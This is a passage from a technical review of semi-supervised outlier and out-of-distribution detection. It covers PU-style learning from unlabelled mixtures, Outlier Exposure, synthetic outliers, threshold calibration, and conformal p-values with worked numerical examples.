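The third is to compare the two detectors on each type of outlier separately, leaving that type out of training. This takes many examples. Ye and colleagues prove a bound on the validation data needed to estimate the difference in recall. The bound grows with $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of outliers in the validation set and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error, so halving the error quadruples the bound. With a handful of examples per type, only large losses will be visible, but the losses on boots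 and wideband misuse were large.

### Learning from an unlabelled mixture

Deep SAD treats unlabelled data as inliers. The classifier that Blanchard and colleagues train to separate verified inliers from an unlabelled mixture does the opposite, and treats the whole mixture as outliers. If a share $\pi$ of the mixture really are outliers, then

$$\text{share of the mixture flagged} = (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR} + \pi\,\text{recall}$$

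At a fixed false positive rate, the detector that flags the largest share of the mixture also has the highest recall. The verified inliers are enough to control the false positive rate. In *Novelty Detection*, an earlier version of the work, Scott and Blanchard stress that with enough data the resulting detector is optimal whatever the distribution of the outliers.

The equation also lets a builder estimate how well the detector works without a single labelled outlier. Suppose the trained classifier flags 100 of 10,000 verified inliers and 250 of 10,000 unlabelled inputs, none of which it trained on. The false positive rate is 1%, so only about 100 of the 250 flagged inputs can be inliers, and precision is at least 60%. Recall can't exceed 1, so the equation also gives a lower limit on the share of outliers:

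$$\pi \ge \frac{0.025-0.01}{1-0.01} \approx 1.5\%$$

If the classifier flags both samples at the same rate, either the mixture contains no outliers or the classifier can't detect them. Blanchard and colleagues show that their method solves the two-sample problem in general, which is the statistical task of deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution.

Rare outliers are the main difficulty. In the example, chance alone makes the two counts differ by about 14. If only ten of the 10,000 unlabelled inputs were outliers, the excess would be too small to distinguish from chance, even if the detector caught all ten. Collecting inputs for a month instead of a day would help, as long as the inliers don't change during that month.

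Görnitz and colleagues object that the method can't work on a live stream because it needs the test inputs during training. This seems too strong, since the classifier can also score later inputs and will find outliers of the types that were in the mixture. It won't reliably find new types until somebody retrains it on newer data. A builder who expects new types could retrain on a schedule and use a one-class detector to look for them between retrainings.

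Many newer detectors are trained on unlabelled data and labelled outliers, rather than unlabelled data and verified inliers. A classifier trained to separate verified inliers from the unlabelled mixture can learn any type of outlier in it, including types that nobody has noticed. Detectors that use labelled outliers instead learn only what those outliers have in common, so they classify the unnoticed types as inliers.

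In *Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI Using a Domain-Agnostic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Mohsenzadeh (2025) train a network on features of small image regions, taken from brain scans of healthy people and a few scans in which experts have outlined a tumour. The network receives a reward of 1 for finding part of a tumour, −1 for missing it and −2 for a false alarm. Half of the regions it trains on come from tumours, which corrects the extreme imbalance between healthy and tumour regions. The results section reports an AUROC of 88.7% for whole images and 96.7% for single pixels, but the abstract swaps the two figures. All the labelled and test tumours were glioblastomas, so the experiment doesn't test whether the detector would find a different disease.

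The amount of unlabelled data matters too. With only one labelled outlier per table, Yao and colleagues found that adding a lot of unlabelled data helped very little. With 50 labelled outliers, increasing the unlabelled examples to 1,000 raised AUPR by more than 0.40 for some models. Deep SAD needs a minimum amount of unlabelled data to learn what is normal, and with less than that, adding labelled outliers could make it worse. But across all their experiments, unlabelled data helped inconsistently, and usually less than better labels did.

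A builder with a live system can often get those better labels from the mixture itself. If analysts check the 250 flagged inputs in the example above, they will find about 150 outliers, perhaps including types that were missing from the training set. The other 100 or so will be inliers that the detector wrongly flagged, and SSAD and Deep SAD can also use these as labelled inliers.

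## Using auxiliary and synthetic outliers when real ones are missing

Developers who have no real outliers, or only one kind, can train a detector on auxiliary outliers, such as random photographs from the web, or synthetic ones, such as points drawn uniformly over the input space. Choosing these outliers amounts to choosing $p_{out}$, the outlier density, which can't be estimated from in-distribution data.

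### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, start from a classifier that sorts inliers into $K$ classes, such as breeds of cat. Their method, Outlier Exposure, fine-tunes the classifier to keep naming the right class for inliers and to give every class the same probability for auxiliary outliers:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\text{inlier}}\big[-\ln f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\,\text{auxiliary}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \ln f_k(x')\Big]$$

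Here $f_k(x)$ is the probability the network gives class $k$, and $\lambda$ weights the auxiliary outliers. With ten classes, the average in the second term is lowest, at 2.30, when each class gets 10%. It is 4.15 for an auxiliary image that gets 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others. The outlier score is the negative of the highest class probability, as for an ordinary classifier.

Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, as auxiliary outliers for small images, ImageNet for larger images, and sentences from Wikipedia for text. They removed any images that also appeared in the test data. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over several kinds of test outlier. CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset to CIFAR-10 with 100 other classes.

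| In-distribution data | Ordinary classifier | With Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Photographs of places | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| Newsgroup posts | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| Film reviews | 61.6 | 89.3 |

These results made auxiliary outliers popular, partly because the auxiliary data didn't have to resemble the test outliers. Training the house-number classifier with ordinary web pictures as outliers raised its AUROC for detecting icons such as emojis from 96.4% to 99.8%.

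The variety of auxiliary outliers mattered more than their number. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, AUPR was 78.5% when the outliers came from ten CIFAR-100 classes, 85.1% with 30 classes, and 85.3% with 50. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million tiny images made almost no difference.

The auxiliary data can also be too easy to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues found that processing the auxiliary text to look more like the in-distribution text significantly improved the text detectors. Otherwise a network can learn a superficial cue, such as Wikipedia's punctuation, instead of content. Giving difficult outliers more weight in training improved detection of the hardest test outliers but slightly worsened detection of simple ones such as noise.

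The method also helped density models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, which assign a higher density to images of house numbers than to the photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned one such model to give auxiliary images a lower density than inliers by a set margin. Its AUROC on house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%, which is still poor given how obviously house numbers differ from the photographs.

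The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures, so newer work uses other collections. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) uses a cleaned subset of 300,000 images and describes several methods that build on Outlier Exposure. MixOE blends inliers with auxiliary outliers, and DivOE synthesises more informative outliers from the auxiliary ones. The paper's own method, MaCS, adds a penalty unless the network's confidence on inliers exceeds its confidence on auxiliary outliers by a set margin.

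### The quantities behind the scores

Outlier Exposure has two simpler alternatives. A plain discriminator learns to separate inliers from auxiliary outliers and ignores the inliers' classes. A classifier with a "background class" puts all the auxiliary outliers in an extra class, $K+1$. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that perfectly trained versions of all three use the same two quantities. One is $c(x)$, the probability that a training example at $x$ is an inlier. The other is $p_k(x)$, the probability that an inlier at $x$ belongs to class $k$. Let $m(x)$ be the highest $p_k(x)$ over all classes.

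For Outlier Exposure, the derivation takes one step. At $x$, a share $c(x)$ of the training examples are inliers, whose labels average to $p_k(x)$. The rest are auxiliary outliers, each with a target of $1/K$ for every class. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the average target, so

$$f_k(x) = c(x)\,p_k(x) + \big(1-c(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}$$

where $c(x)$ counts each auxiliary outlier according to its weight in the loss. Taking the highest class probability gives the third of these measures of how normal an input is:

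$$n_1 = c(x), \qquad n_2 = c(x)\,m(x), \qquad n_3 = c(x)\Big(m(x)-\frac{1}{K}\Big)+\frac{1}{K}$$

The discriminator computes $n_1$. A network with a background class can give either $n_1$, which is 1 minus the background probability, or $n_2$, which is the highest probability among the ordinary classes. Energy-based detection, another popular method, also ranks inputs by $n_1$.

The next table applies the three measures to an invented classifier for ten breeds of cat.

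| Input | $c$ | $m$ | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a tabby | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Cat of mixed breed | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.475 | 0.480 |
| Cartoon of a Siamese | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.470 | 0.465 | 0.518 |
| Truck | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.110 |

The discriminator scores the mixed-breed cat as far more normal than the cartoon. With $n_2$ their scores are almost tied, and with $n_3$ the cartoon scores as more normal. If later outliers follow the same distribution as the auxiliary ones, $n_1$ is the best possible score because it ranks inputs in the same order as $r(x)$. The other two would then unnecessarily flag inliers whose class is unclear. If later outliers are different, $m(x)$ is useful because it doesn't depend on which auxiliary outliers the builder chose.

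When all $K$ classes are equally likely, the bracket in $n_3$ is zero, so Outlier Exposure's score is $1/K$ whether the input is certainly an inlier or certainly an outlier. $n_2$ avoids this problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend $n_2$ as the safest choice when a builder doesn't know what to expect, but they say the differences are small in practice.

### Near and far outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested these methods with auxiliary photographs from OpenImages, a large public collection. The table shows the percentage of outliers each detector missed at a false positive rate of 5%, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. "Shared" means the discriminator and an ordinary classifier were one network with separate outputs.

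| Detector | House numbers | Classrooms | CIFAR-100 | Mean of seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no auxiliary outliers | 47.9 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 53.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 9.6 | 0.0 | 54.1 | 15.2 |
| Background class, $n_1$ | 2.4 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 |
| Background class, $n_2$ | 7.5 | 0.0 | 55.2 | 16.5 |
| Separate discriminator, $n_1$ | 6.2 | 0.0 | 83.8 | 23.5 |
| Shared discriminator, $n_1$ | 4.7 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 19.6 |
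| Shared discriminator and classifier, $n_2$ | 8.6 | 0.0 | 58.8 | 16.0 |

Auxiliary outliers greatly improved detection of outliers far from the training data, such as house numbers and classrooms. They helped little with the nearer outliers in CIFAR-100, such as pickup trucks, which resemble the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10. Detectors that relied on the discriminator alone did worse on CIFAR-100 than the ordinary classifier.

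With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the near outliers, no auxiliary method beat the ordinary classifier. The classifier missed 80.6% of these outliers, Outlier Exposure missed 84.6%, and the shared discriminator missed 95.3%. Random scores would miss 95%, so the discriminator did no better than chance on them, although it missed only 10.8% of house numbers. Averaging results over mostly distant outliers hides this kind of failure.

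Part of the explanation may be that both CIFAR sets come from 80 Million Tiny Images and OpenImages doesn't. The shared discriminator for CIFAR-10 missed 0.04% of held-out OpenImages pictures, which is suspiciously few for such a varied collection. It may have learned to recognise differences in resizing or compression, which can't separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The other test set it did badly on was 80 Million Tiny Images itself, where it missed 53.9%. A builder can reduce this risk by taking auxiliary outliers from the same cameras or websites as the inliers and processing both in exactly the same way.

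Sharing layers with a discriminator also made the ordinary classifier better at detecting outliers, even though its part of the loss used only inliers. Its confidence scores missed 29.3% of outliers on average after shared training, compared with 53.0% after normal training. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't fall. If a system already has a classifier, training a discriminator on the same layers is therefore probably better than building a separate discriminator.

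### How many auxiliary images a detector needs

Many detectors have only a single class of inliers to learn from. In 2019, one-class methods seemed better in this setting even when auxiliary outliers were available. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained a network on inlier images alone to predict which rotation and shift they had applied to each one. It beat a classifier trained on both inliers and auxiliary images. They concluded that self-supervision, where the training labels come from the images themselves, can surpass full supervision.

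In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues repeated the comparison and got the opposite result. The table gives mean AUROC in percent, with one class as the inliers and the other classes of the same benchmark as the test outliers.

| Year | Method | Auxiliary outliers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Predicting rotations and shifts | no | 90.1 | 85.7 |
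| 2019 | Classifier | yes | 87.3 | 56.1 |
| 2019 | Predicting rotations and shifts | yes | 95.6 | – |
| 2020 | Deep SAD | yes | 94.5 | 96.7 |
| 2020 | Hypersphere classifier | yes | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| 2020 | Classifier | yes | 96.1 | 97.7 |

The classifier's AUROC on ImageNet rose from 56.1% in 2019 to 97.7% in Ruff and colleagues' experiments, too large a gap to be chance. They weren't certain why. The 2019 classifier used focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult examples, but they still reached 97.5% with that loss. They suggest that the earlier researchers may not have balanced inliers and auxiliary outliers in each training batch. Since the new figures average ten runs for every class, the 2019 classifier was most likely poorly trained. Auxiliary outliers still offer only a modest advantage on CIFAR-10, since Sohn and colleagues later reached 92.5% without any.

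The hypersphere classifier in the table is a relative of Deep SAD. It maps inliers close to the origin with a network $\phi$ and treats $e^{-\|\phi(x)\|^2}$ as the probability that $x$ is an inlier. Substituting this into the cross-entropy loss gives

$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} \|\phi(x)\|^2 & \text{for an inlier} \\ -\ln\!\big(1-e^{-\|\phi(x)\|^2}\big) & \text{for an outlier}\end{cases}$$

An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 from the origin has a loss of 2.35, and one at 10 has a loss of 0.00005. As in Deep SAD, outliers that look normal have a strong effect on training, and distant ones have almost none. The detector accepts only points inside a sphere, whereas a plain classifier accepts half of its feature space.

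The plain classifier and the hypersphere classifier both needed surprisingly few auxiliary images. On ImageNet, the plain classifier with 64 random photographs beat the 2019 one-class method's score of 85.7%. On CIFAR-10, it needed 128 to compete with methods that used none. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, found that 256 were enough to beat the best ImageNet result at the time. A single well-chosen image gave an AUROC of 79.3%, though there is no obvious way to choose that image without outliers to test on. With fewer than 32 auxiliary images, the hypersphere classifier did better than the plain one.

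Ruff and colleagues think so few photographs suffice because each contains information at many scales, from fine textures to whole objects. To test this, they blurred the 64 auxiliary images, which removes the finest detail first. AUROC fell quickly even with slight blurring. The result fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the inliers stayed sharp. A classifier could learn only to separate sharp images from blurred ones, and would then fail on sharp outliers.

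These findings hold for photographs of everyday objects, but Liznerski and colleagues found limits. The detectors needed more auxiliary images when the in-distribution data combined many classes. Random web pictures helped little on images of textures and on MVTec's photographs of manufactured parts. A holiday snapshot differs from a photograph of an intact screw in almost every respect, so a network can separate them without using any detail of the screw's thread. On the simple images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, plain classifiers needed a lot of auxiliary data, while one-class methods did well with a single auxiliary image.

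Liznerski and colleagues also tried using no training images at all. They gave CLIP, the network pre-trained on images and text, two captions: "a photo of a cat", for instance, and "a photo of something". If $a$ and $b$ are the image's similarities to the first and second caption, the outlier score is

$$s(x) = \frac{e^{100b}}{e^{100a}+e^{100b}}$$

With similarities of 0.25 and 0.22, the score is about 0.05. The method set records on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests at the time. It requires inliers that a short caption can name, which rules out most machine logs. CLIP may also have learned about the test outliers from its 400 million training pairs, although its developers found that removing overlapping images made little difference to its classification accuracy.

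### Mixing known outliers with uniform points

A builder who has labelled outliers of one type can add synthetic ones to cover the types that are missing. Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, train a classifier to separate inliers from a mixture of the two:

$$p_{out}(x) = (1-w)\,p_{known}(x) + w\,u(x)$$

where $u$ is a uniform density over the input space and $w$ is the synthetic share. Take the earlier example with inliers from N(0,1) and known outliers from N(4,1). Let half of the training outliers be known ones and draw the other half uniformly from −10 to 10, which adds 0.025 to $p_{out}$ everywhere in that range. At −4, the ratio is now

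$$r(-4) = \frac{0.00013}{0.025 + \text{almost } 0} \approx 0.005$$

compared with 26 billion for the known outliers alone. The next table shows what an ideal detector does when it accepts every input with a ratio above 1.

| Training outliers | Accepted region | False positive rate | Recall on N(4,1) | Recall on N(−4,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known only | below 2 | 2.3% | 97.7% | almost 0% |
| Half known, half uniform | −2.35 to 2.01 | 3.1% | 97.7% | 95.0% |
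| Uniform only | −2.04 to 2.04 | 4.2% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

One could train the detector on 1,000 inliers, 500 known outliers and 500 uniformly sampled points, and flag an input when its estimated probability of being an outlier exceeds 50%. The uniform points raise the false-alarm rate by 0.8 percentage points but make the novel type of outlier detectable. The classifier needs a hidden layer to reject inputs at both ends of the range.

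The known outliers add almost nothing here, since uniform points alone would do nearly as well. They matter in cases like the stuck sensor, whose readings cluster around zero. If half the training outliers were stuck readings and half were uniform points, an ideal classifier would reject a narrow band around zero and everything beyond 2.35 on either side. Training on only one kind of outlier can't produce both boundaries.

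According to Lau and colleagues, synthetic outliers solve two problems. The first is the problem at −4, that a novel outlier can pass as normal where both inliers and known outliers are rare. The second is that the ideal classifier can be hard to learn. Suppose the inlier density is a triangle that falls to zero at 1, and the density of known outliers is another triangle that rises from zero at 1. Both densities are continuous, but the ideal probability of being an inlier jumps from 100% to 0% there, and a network can approximate a jump only with very steep slopes.

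If the inlier triangle has height 1 and falls in a straight line from 0 to 1, adding the same uniform half removes the jump. Just below 1 the probability becomes

$$c(x) = \frac{1-x}{(1-x)+0.025}$$

which is 80% at 0.9, 50% at 0.975 and 0% at 1. The fall is still steep but it is continuous.

Lau and colleagues use this kind of regularity to prove that, as the data grow, the error of neural network classifiers trained on the mixture converges to the lowest possible error at an optimal rate. Blanchard and colleagues had already proved guarantees for learning from an unlabelled mixture in 2010, so this is the first theoretical result for semi-supervised detection, as Lau and colleagues claim, only if the term excludes that setting. The lowest possible error is also defined on the mixture the builder chose, so a classifier can reach it and still miss real novel outliers that lie where inliers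 are common.

Lau and colleagues found that adding synthetic outliers consistently improved detection on five benchmarks. Adding them also improved other classification-based detectors, including some that their theory doesn't cover.

### Synthetic outliers in many dimensions

Uniformly sampled points can cover the range of one feature well, but covering a space with many features would take impractically many points. Suppose each feature of the inliers follows N(0,1) and the synthetic points are uniform from −10 to 10 in every feature. The chance that a synthetic point lies between −2 and 2 in all $d$ features is $0.2^d$, which is 4% for two features and about one in ten million for ten.

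With 100 features, inliers lie at a distance of about 10 from the centre and synthetic points at about 58. Even a million draws would almost certainly include none within 40 of the centre. A classifier could put its boundary at 15 or 35 without making any training errors, so it might classify an outlier at 20 as normal. Using fewer features, or drawing from a smaller box around the inliers, makes the synthetic points more useful.

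Images have thousands of features, and nearly every image sampled uniformly at random looks like television static. Bitterwolf and colleagues see little reason to expect that learning to tell photographs from static would help a network recognise unfamiliar objects. Adding noise to real images isn't much better. When Hendrycks and colleagues used distorted inliers as training outliers in 2018, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

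Generating outliers close to the boundary avoids wasting points in remote regions. In the example with 100 features, moving copies of the inliers to 1.5 times their distance from the centre puts synthetic outliers at a distance of about 15, so the classifier has to place its boundary between roughly 10 and 15. For images, a generator has to find the boundary. In a method Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, a generative network learns to produce images near the edge of the in-distribution data while the classifier learns to make low-confidence predictions on them.

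Hendrycks and colleagues found that real auxiliary images helped more than generated ones. On CIFAR-10, generated images raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further fine-tuning on real images with Outlier Exposure raised it to 97.2%. On CIFAR-100, the three figures were 67.2%, 69.3% and 77.9%. Lee and colleagues tuned their method separately for each kind of test outlier, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used one default setting for all. The default setting probably weakened the generator, but it is closer to what someone building a detector without outliers can do.

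Corrupting inliers is easier than training a generator. *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability* (Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani, 2021) applies 15 corruptions, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity each. Treating every corrupted image as an outlier improved detection, but it reduced the network's classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.2% to 76.6%, because a mildly corrupted image, such as a slightly blurred apple, still belongs to its original class.

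Techapanurak and colleagues give each corruption a label between inlier and outlier. They first measure an ordinary classifier's accuracy $a$ on images with that corruption. They then train a new network to give the true class of each corrupted image a probability of $a$ and to divide the remaining $1-a$ equally among the other classes. If heavy blur reduces accuracy to 40% on 100 classes, the target is 40% for the true class and about 0.6% for each of the others. They report better detection than earlier methods on the standard tests. The approach suits a system that should become less confident when image quality drops. It would be a nuisance where blurred inputs are common and people want the system to handle them.

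Synthetic outliers have suited factory inspection best, because builders know roughly what a defect looks like and random web images are of little use. There are now enough techniques to warrant a benchmark, *ASBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *Anomaly Detection by Effectively Leveraging Synthetic Images* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2025) divides the techniques into two groups, which trade realism against effort. A simple rule, such as drawing a dark line across a photograph of a metal plate, takes almost no effort or computation, but the network may learn to spot the line's artificial edges. A diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise, can produce a more convincing scratch but takes more work and computation. It may also produce plates with no visible defect, and training on those as outliers would teach the detector to flag good products, so someone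 should check a sample first.

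## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

Most papers compare detectors by AUROC, which needs no threshold, but a detector in use needs one to decide which inputs to flag. *Critical Review for One-class Classification* (Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues, 2024) calls the threshold the main challenge for one-class methods and says most research overlooks it. In-distribution data are enough to set a threshold that limits false alarms. To estimate what the detector will miss, a builder also needs outliers, preferably of types not used in training.

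### A threshold from held-out inliers

The builder chooses a target false positive rate $\alpha$, then scores $n$ verified inliers that the detector did not train on. The threshold is the $k$-th largest of these scores, where $k$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 1,000 inliers and a target of 1%, $k$ is 10, so the detector flags any input that scores above the tenth-largest inlier score.

Scores on the training data are unsuitable for setting the threshold, because a detector usually fits those examples more closely than new ones. In the extreme case of a nearest-neighbour detector, every training example is its own nearest neighbour and scores zero, so a threshold taken from those scores would flag almost every new input.

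The true false positive rate also depends on which inliers the builder happened to hold out. As Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, explain, it follows a known distribution whatever the detector, provided that the scores have no ties:

$$\text{FPR} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad \text{standard deviation} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

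The table applies this to a target of 1%.

| Held-out inliers | Threshold | Standard deviation of the true rate | Range that holds the true rate 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | largest score | 1.0 points | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10th largest | 0.3 points | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100th largest | 0.1 points | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With 100 held-out inliers, the error is as large as the target, and there is a 13% chance that the true rate is above 2%. A builder who can't accept that risk can use a higher threshold. With 1,000 held-out inliers, setting the threshold at the sixth-largest score keeps the true rate below 1% with more than 90% probability. With fewer than 230, even setting it at the largest score can't give 90% confidence.

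### How many alarms are real

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but it can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is an outlier and that the detector has a recall of 90%. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 outliers, of which it catches 90, and 99,900 inliers, of which it flags 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are outliers,

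$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

Even catching all 100 outliers would raise precision only to 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% with recall still at 90%, but raising the threshold normally lowers recall too.

Setting such a low rate also takes more data. With fewer than 1,111 held-out inliers, $k$ rounds down to zero and the builder has no valid threshold. Even with 10,000, the standard deviation of the false positive rate is 0.03 percentage points, a third of the target. Starting from the workload is often easier. If staff can check 200 alarms per 100,000 inputs, the false positive rate has to be below about 0.2%.

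### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison with held-out inliers as a number for each input. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study it in detail. For held-out inliers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, often called the calibration set, it is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

If 4 of 999 held-out inliers score at least as high as a new input, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Flagging every input with $p(x) \le \alpha$ gives exactly the threshold described above. (Novello and colleagues print the formula with the inequality reversed, which would give outliers the largest p-values.)

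The guarantee is that $P(p(x) \le t) \le t$ for any new inlier and any $t$. It requires only that the new inlier and the held-out ones be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new inlier is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. Because the p-value counts the new input along with the $n$ held-out inliers, it cannot be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. With 50 held-out inliers, this minimum is about 0.02, so a detector with a target of 1% cannot flag anything.

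In the example above, 92% of the inputs flagged at a p-value threshold of 0.01 were inliers, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean a 1% chance that the input is an inlier. Valid p-values also don't guarantee high recall. A detector that assigns scores at random has valid p-values, but at a false positive rate of 1% it catches only 1% of outliers.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a builder might have drawn, but a builder usually has only one. Bates and colleagues therefore derive larger, corrected p-values that are valid at every threshold simultaneously for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. Using these larger p-values lowers the detector's recall somewhat.

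Novello and colleagues apply this correction to AUROC on two benchmarks. At 99% confidence, it lowers AUROC by about 1 to 2 points on images, which is more than the margin by which many methods have set records. It lowers most methods' scores by similar amounts, so it doesn't by itself overturn a ranking. The correction accounts only for chance in the sample of inliers, and the recall in the calculation still depends on which outliers the benchmark contains.

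#### Many inputs at once

A builder who scores a large batch may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are inliers. To do this, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, where $q$ is the target rate. It then flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values.

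The smallest possible p-value matters much more here. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 10%, flagging just one input requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, which takes at least 9,999 held-out inliers. If 20 inputs all get the smallest possible p-value, 499 held-out inliers are enough to flag them all.

All the p-values in a batch depend on the same calibration set, so they tend to be too low or too high together. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate. However, Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers, can raise too many false alarms. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a Fisher's test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm about 20% of the time.

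A detector with a false discovery rate of 10% could still have a few days on which most alarms are false, because the rate is an average. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead bounds the actual share of alarms in a batch that are false.

P-values of this kind work with any detector. *Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation* computes them from an autoencoder's reconstruction error to find new cell types, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents nonconform, a software package for them.

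### Letting labelled outliers choose the model

A builder with some labelled outliers could use a one-class method or a classifier, and it is hard to know beforehand which will work better. Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) show in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* that trying several models on the new inputs and keeping the one that flags the most breaks the guarantee on the false positive rate. This selection favours models with high false positive rates, because they tend to flag the most inputs. With 250 held-out inliers and a target of 10%, a model's actual false positive rate has a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points. If 100 equally good models had unrelated errors, the highest rate among them would average almost 15%.

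Their alternative uses labelled outliers both to choose the models and to adjust the p-values. It works as follows:

1. Split the inliers and the labelled outliers into training and calibration sets.
2. Train a collection of one-class models and classifiers to score how normal an input is. Choose the one with the largest gap between its median score on the calibration outliers and its median score on the calibration inliers together with the new input.
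3. Train one-class models on the outliers alone, and choose one of them in a similar way.
4. Compute two p-values for the new input. The first, $u_0$, is small if the input looks unlike the inliers. The second, $u_1$, is small if it looks unlike the known outliers.
5. Compute the ratio $r = u_0/u_1$ for the new input and for every calibration inlier. The final p-value is the rank of the new input's ratio among all of them, divided by $n+1$.

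The ratio is not a valid p-value, so the last step ranks it. Ranking restores the guarantee because every step after training treats the new input exactly like a calibration inlier. The guarantee does not depend on the labelled outliers, so unrepresentative ones do not cause extra false alarms.

Suppose there are ten calibration outliers and nearly all inliers get the smallest possible $u_1$, which is 1/11. A new input of a known type with $u_0 = 0.02$ and $u_1 = 0.55$ has a ratio $u_0/u_1$ of 0.036. An inlier needs a $u_0$ below about 0.0033 to have a lower ratio, so using the labels reduces the input's final p-value from 0.02 to about 0.003. A novel outlier with the same $u_0$ and a $u_1$ of 1/11 keeps its p-value of 0.02, so the labels don't make it harder to detect here.

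The adjustment can do harm when inliers resemble the known outliers. If half the inliers have a $u_1$ of 0.55, unrelated to their $u_0$, the novel outlier's p-value rises to about 0.07, and the detector no longer flags it at a threshold of 0.05. As a rough check, Liang and colleagues derive that the adjustment is likely to help on known types of outlier if the average $u_1$ among inliers is below $1/\ln(n_1+1)$, where $n_1$ is the number of calibration outliers. For 50 outliers, that is about 0.25.

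The choice of model can also correct a one-class model that scores outliers as more normal than inliers. This can happen when a stuck sensor gives readings that are all close to the average. The method uses the labelled outliers to detect the problem, then reverses the sign of the score.

Liang and colleagues tested the combined method with six kinds of one-class model and six kinds of classifier. They compared it with the best one-class model and the best classifier, both chosen using the test results. On photographs of animals, with hamsters and guinea pigs as the inliers, one-class models did better when there were few labelled outliers, and classifiers did badly when inliers greatly outnumbered outliers. The combined method came close to the better of the two in most settings and sometimes beat both. On two medical tables, classifiers did better than one-class models, and the combined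 method did worse than the best classifier. The test outliers came from the same classes as the labelled ones, so the tests didn't measure how well the method detects new types of outlier.

Splitting the data is a drawback when there are few examples. Liang and colleagues also offer a cross-validated version that catches more outliers but has to retrain models for each new input. *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (Huo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method whose scores can draw on verified inliers, labelled outliers and unlabelled inputs together, while still using every verified inlier for calibration. In its general form, the method recomputes the score for every reordering of the new input and the calibration inliers, almost 40 million for just ten inliers. If the scoring treats the new input and the $n$ calibration inliers alike, $n+1$ scores are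 enough. The method can also choose among several testing procedures without setting aside more data.

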